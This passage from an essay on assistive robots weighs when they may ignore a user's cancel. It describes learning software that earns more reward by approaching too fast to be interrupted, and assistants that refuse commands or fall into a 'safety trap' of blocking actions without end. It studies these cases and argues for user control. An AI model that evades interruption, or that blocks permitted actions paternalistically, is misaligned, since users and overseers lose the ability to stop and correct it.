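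In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the fully obedient robot. The paper suggests a check for missing features, in which the robot obeys its user for an initial period (ten orders in the simulations) and records how often its software would have chosen differently based on just one order. If the software would often have disobeyed, it is probably missing relevant features, and the robot should go on obeying.

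Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience". The case for obeying a cancel when the robot is near someone's face is probably stronger than these results suggest. The simulations used artificial users, and no decision affected the next, so no single refusal could do lasting harm.

### Learning from interruptions

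A robot that obeys every cancel may still learn to avoid being cancelled. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot has reason to stay indoors, although nobody intended that.

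A more worrying possibility is that a feeding robot learns to make canceling harder. Suppose its software receives a reward of 1 for each sip it delivers and can approach the mouth slowly or quickly. Users cancel 20% of slow approaches but only 5% of fast ones, because a fast cup arrives before their signal does. The average reward is 0.8 for a slow approach and 0.95 for a fast one, so the software learns to move fast. This can happen even though the software has no representation of the cancel switch and no aim of defeating it.

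Orseau and Armstrong propose making the software learn as though nobody would interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on the learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a running estimate of the reward that will follow each action. Sarsa bases its estimate on what the robot does next, including a retreat that the user forced on it, so it learns the 0.8 and the 0.95. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best action available next, whether or not the robot takes it. It therefore values the robot's two approaches at 1 each, and the fast one loses its advantage. Orseau and Armstrong also describe a modified Sarsa that replaces the forced action with one the software would have chosen.

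The mathematical guarantee requires the robot to keep exploring, so during training it must sometimes ignore a cancel. The share of cancels it ignores has to shrink towards zero, but one schedule in the paper allows it to be as high as 7% after a million steps. Engineers could accept that in a simulation, but not when the robot is holding a fork near someone's eye. The paper leaves open whether the remedy extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a robot's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Discarding the interrupted attempts from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because that can introduce its own bias.

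The remedy also assumes that the designers have specified the reward correctly and that interruptions are external to the task. These assumptions fit a warehouse robot interrupted because of rain better than a robot helping with a meal. In the off-switch game, a cancel is valuable because it shows that the robot may be wrong about what the user wants. Software that ignored cancels would keep offering tea to someone who dislikes it. An assistive robot could use cancels to learn which drink to offer and when, but not how fast to approach or from which side. Limits on speed and distance would stay outside the learned software, so that it could never increase its reward by leaving the user less time to cancel.

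### Three possible rules

A designer could make the robot stop immediately whenever the user cancels, make it end the action by the safest route, or let it refuse in a few narrow cases the user has agreed to beforehand.

Stopping immediately when the user cancels is the easiest rule to remember, build and test. Every exception needs software to decide whether it applies, and that software may be the part that has failed. The rule also rules out paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots built around norms chosen by experts could take away people's right to make free choices. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* describes a robot that refuses other tasks until a patient has taken her medicine. A feeding arm that finished a bite after its user cancelled, because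 the user was underweight, would be doing much the same.

Disability-rights arguments make this objection stronger. Other people have often overruled disabled people, supposedly for their own good, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities lists the freedom to make one's own choices among its general principles. Needing help to lift a cup is not evidence of poor judgement about whether to drink from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone, but add that this argument "clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability".

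The best argument for the safest route is also about equality. People without disabilities can't freeze in mid-step either. They put the foot down and then stand still, and an exoskeleton that does this gives its wearer the same kind of control. The rule's weakness is that "safest" leaves the designer, or the software, a lot of discretion. An arm might finish delivering a mouthful because backing away was judged riskier. Designers can prevent this by fixing in advance what the robot may do after a cancel and for how long. For example, they might let an exoskeleton complete only one step, and let an arm back away but never move closer to the mouth.

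People who think robots should sometimes refuse commands often point to guide dogs, which refuse to step into the road when a car is coming. *See Spot Guide* (2024), which describes a guide robot designed with a guide-dog handler, calls this a critical safety skill. According to Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), a robot that did the same would have to keep a standing goal such as the user's safety, interpret the immediate command, infer the plan behind it, check that plan against both the standing goal and the goal of the command, and resolve any conflict, if possible by proposing an alternative.

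The comparison with a guide dog is limited, because a dog that refuses a command to go stays where it is, while a robot that refuses a cancel keeps moving. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) formalizes the argument and has the same limitation. In its model, a person proposes actions and an assistant either carries them out or blocks them, and blocking always leaves the situation unchanged. The model can therefore show why an exoskeleton should refuse to walk into traffic, but it cannot represent a stop that causes a fall.

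Hornig and Mirsky also identify a problem with refusing, which they call a safety trap. Their assistant earns a reward for each harmful action it blocks and nothing for reaching the person's goal, so it can earn more by blocking one action after another forever than by letting the person reach the goal. A feeding arm with similar incentives might prevent choking by never letting its user drink. In the model, the person can avoid the trap if a safe path to the goal exists, because they recognise actions that lead straight to the goal and can keep proposing them. The model also assumes that the assistant always recognises harm correctly.

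A robot's refusal to cancel is easiest to justify when the user chose it in advance. Someone with frequent spasms might ask a robotic arm to ignore presses of the cancel button shorter than a fifth of a second, or to require two presses while the arm is far from their face. This is hardly paternalism, since the user is preventing their own involuntary movements from interrupting what they want to do. The choice is less voluntary if a clinic or insurer makes the setting a condition of getting the device. The user may also face a situation they didn't foresee when they agreed to it. They should therefore be able to change the setting whenever the robot is at rest, and a second, deliberate cancel should normally override the refusal.

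In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) propose a more general rule. A robot that refuses a command must give its reasons. The user may overrule a refusal that protects only the user, but not one that protects other people, because they haven't consented to the risk. The paper isn't entirely consistent, since they also say that a blind person should not be able to overrule a robot guide dog that refuses to cross in front of a car. The rule still fits the ceiling panel case, where the arm should refuse to open its hand until the colleague has moved.

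Applied to the five cases, the rules lead to these results:

| Case | Stop immediately | End the action by the safest route | Refuse in agreed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental press | Cup stops, and the user restarts it | Cup stops, or backs off if very close | Arm may ignore very short presses |
| Spasm on the switch | Cup stops, perhaps many times a meal | Cup stops and keeps clear of the hand | Arm may require a second press, which delays real cancels |
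| Frightened, confused user | Cup stops, possibly still near the face | Cup backs away, and a caregiver takes over | Arm might continue because of an agreement the user has forgotten |
| Exoskeleton in mid-step | Wearer may fall | Exoskeleton finishes the step and stands | Same as the safest route |
| Panel above a colleague | Safe only if stopping means holding on | Arm holds the panel still | Arm won't let go until the colleague has moved |

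The safest route handles all five at least tolerably, so refusals would add little. In mid-step and under the panel, a robot that "refuses" is only ending the action in a way that doesn't injure anyone. Refusals would mainly help by filtering out unintended signals, which the user can choose, and in rare cases like the pan of hot oil, where stopping leaves a bystander in danger. An arm could be allowed to finish moving the pan away, because that motion doesn't touch the user. But it would need to recognise the child reliably, and a designer who doubted that it could would do better to have it stop and sound an alarm.

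Binding advance agreements are hardest to defend when the user is confused. If a feeding arm continued because the user had consented a month earlier, it would be feeding a frightened person who was trying to make it stop.

### Responsibility for an unused veto

If users can always cancel, they may seem responsible when they don't. *Help, hope, and hype* (Clausen, Fetz and colleagues, 2017), which discusses this issue for robots controlled by brain signals, proposes that every semi-autonomous system should include some form of veto. It notes that a person could be liable for failing to use the veto, "just as a driver may be responsible for failing to apply brakes".

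They also describe responsibility that begins before an accident. Someone who uses an unpredictable robot to pick up a baby may be negligent even if they can't prevent the accident once it starts. A driver with epilepsy may likewise be responsible for a crash during a seizure if they knowingly skipped their medication. Manufacturers also have duties in design and marketing, including telling users about the risks.

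Other writers on brain-controlled devices also tend to put responsibility on the user. A 2018 legal analysis by Bublitz, Wolkenstein and colleagues, as summarised by the research project INTERFACES, found that users will usually be responsible even if a computer controls the harmful event. Using a machine that might foreseeably do something unforeseeable can be enough for negligence. According to the review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, most researchers in one survey agreed that users are responsible for what they do with such a device. Some ethicists compare the user to a dog's owner, while others would treat an unintended movement as a flaw in the product.

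The comparison with a driver fails if the veto is too slow. Drivers choose their speed and can leave more room when the road is wet, but software often sets the speed of a robotic arm. Suppose an arm moving at 0.2 metres per second swings towards a caregiver's face from 20 centimetres away. The user has one second to stop it. Clausen and colleagues' example of a veto is a deliberate eye movement, and eye signals took about 1.5 seconds on average to start a movement in one arm exoskeleton. With that delay, the arm would hit the caregiver half a second before it registered the veto, even if the user reacted at once. Blaming the user for not vetoing would mean holding them responsible for a collision they couldn't have prevented.

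Clausen and colleagues partly anticipate this by saying that whether a system is safe, ethical and legal to use depends on how reliable its veto signal is. Their proposal would be fairer with an explicit test of timing. A user should be held responsible for not using the veto only if that user had enough time, between the first noticeable sign of danger and the injury, to notice the danger, signal and stop the robot, and only if stopping would have helped. For example, a wearer who didn't cancel mid-step because the exoskeleton would have frozen and dropped them has done nothing wrong.

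Without such a test, a manufacturer could add a slow veto and point to it after every accident, and would then have less reason to make the robot slower or safer. Users would have a reason to cancel at the slightest doubt. The people with the most severe paralysis would bear the most blame, because they tend to rely on the slowest signals and leave the most to the software. Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues (2018), in *Doing Things with Thoughts*, distinguish between users who control each step of a movement and those who only select a goal, such as getting the cup. A user who selected only the goal did not choose the path along which the robot hit the caregiver.

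The argument about the baby still holds despite this objection, because it concerns the decision to use the robot at all. A parent who knows that the veto takes two seconds and often fails has a reason not to lift a baby with the robot. But the parent can know this only if the manufacturer has measured the delay and disclosed it. A paralysed parent also gives up more by being careful, because they may have no other way to hold their child. INTERFACES suggests reconsidering liability for negligence when a device restores a lost ability.

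Slavkovik and colleagues would let users explicitly accept liability when they overrule a robot's refusal. This could work when there is time to talk, for instance if an exoskeleton advises against a walk on wet ground, but it can't work when a frightened user cancels in half a second. The user isn't agreeing to anything at that moment, and asking them to accept liability before the robot stops would delay the stop.

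A timing test needs evidence about what happened in those seconds. Clausen and colleagues suggest a device that continuously records how the system is working, which could help a court distinguish a malfunction from misuse. They also point out that this surveillance invades users' privacy and arguably discriminates against them, since people who don't use assistive devices aren't recorded in this way. A recorder that kept only the last 30 seconds, and saved them only after a collision or a cancel, would lessen these problems. It should store both when the user's signal began and when the software recognised it. Otherwise, a veto given in time but detected too late would look like one given too late.
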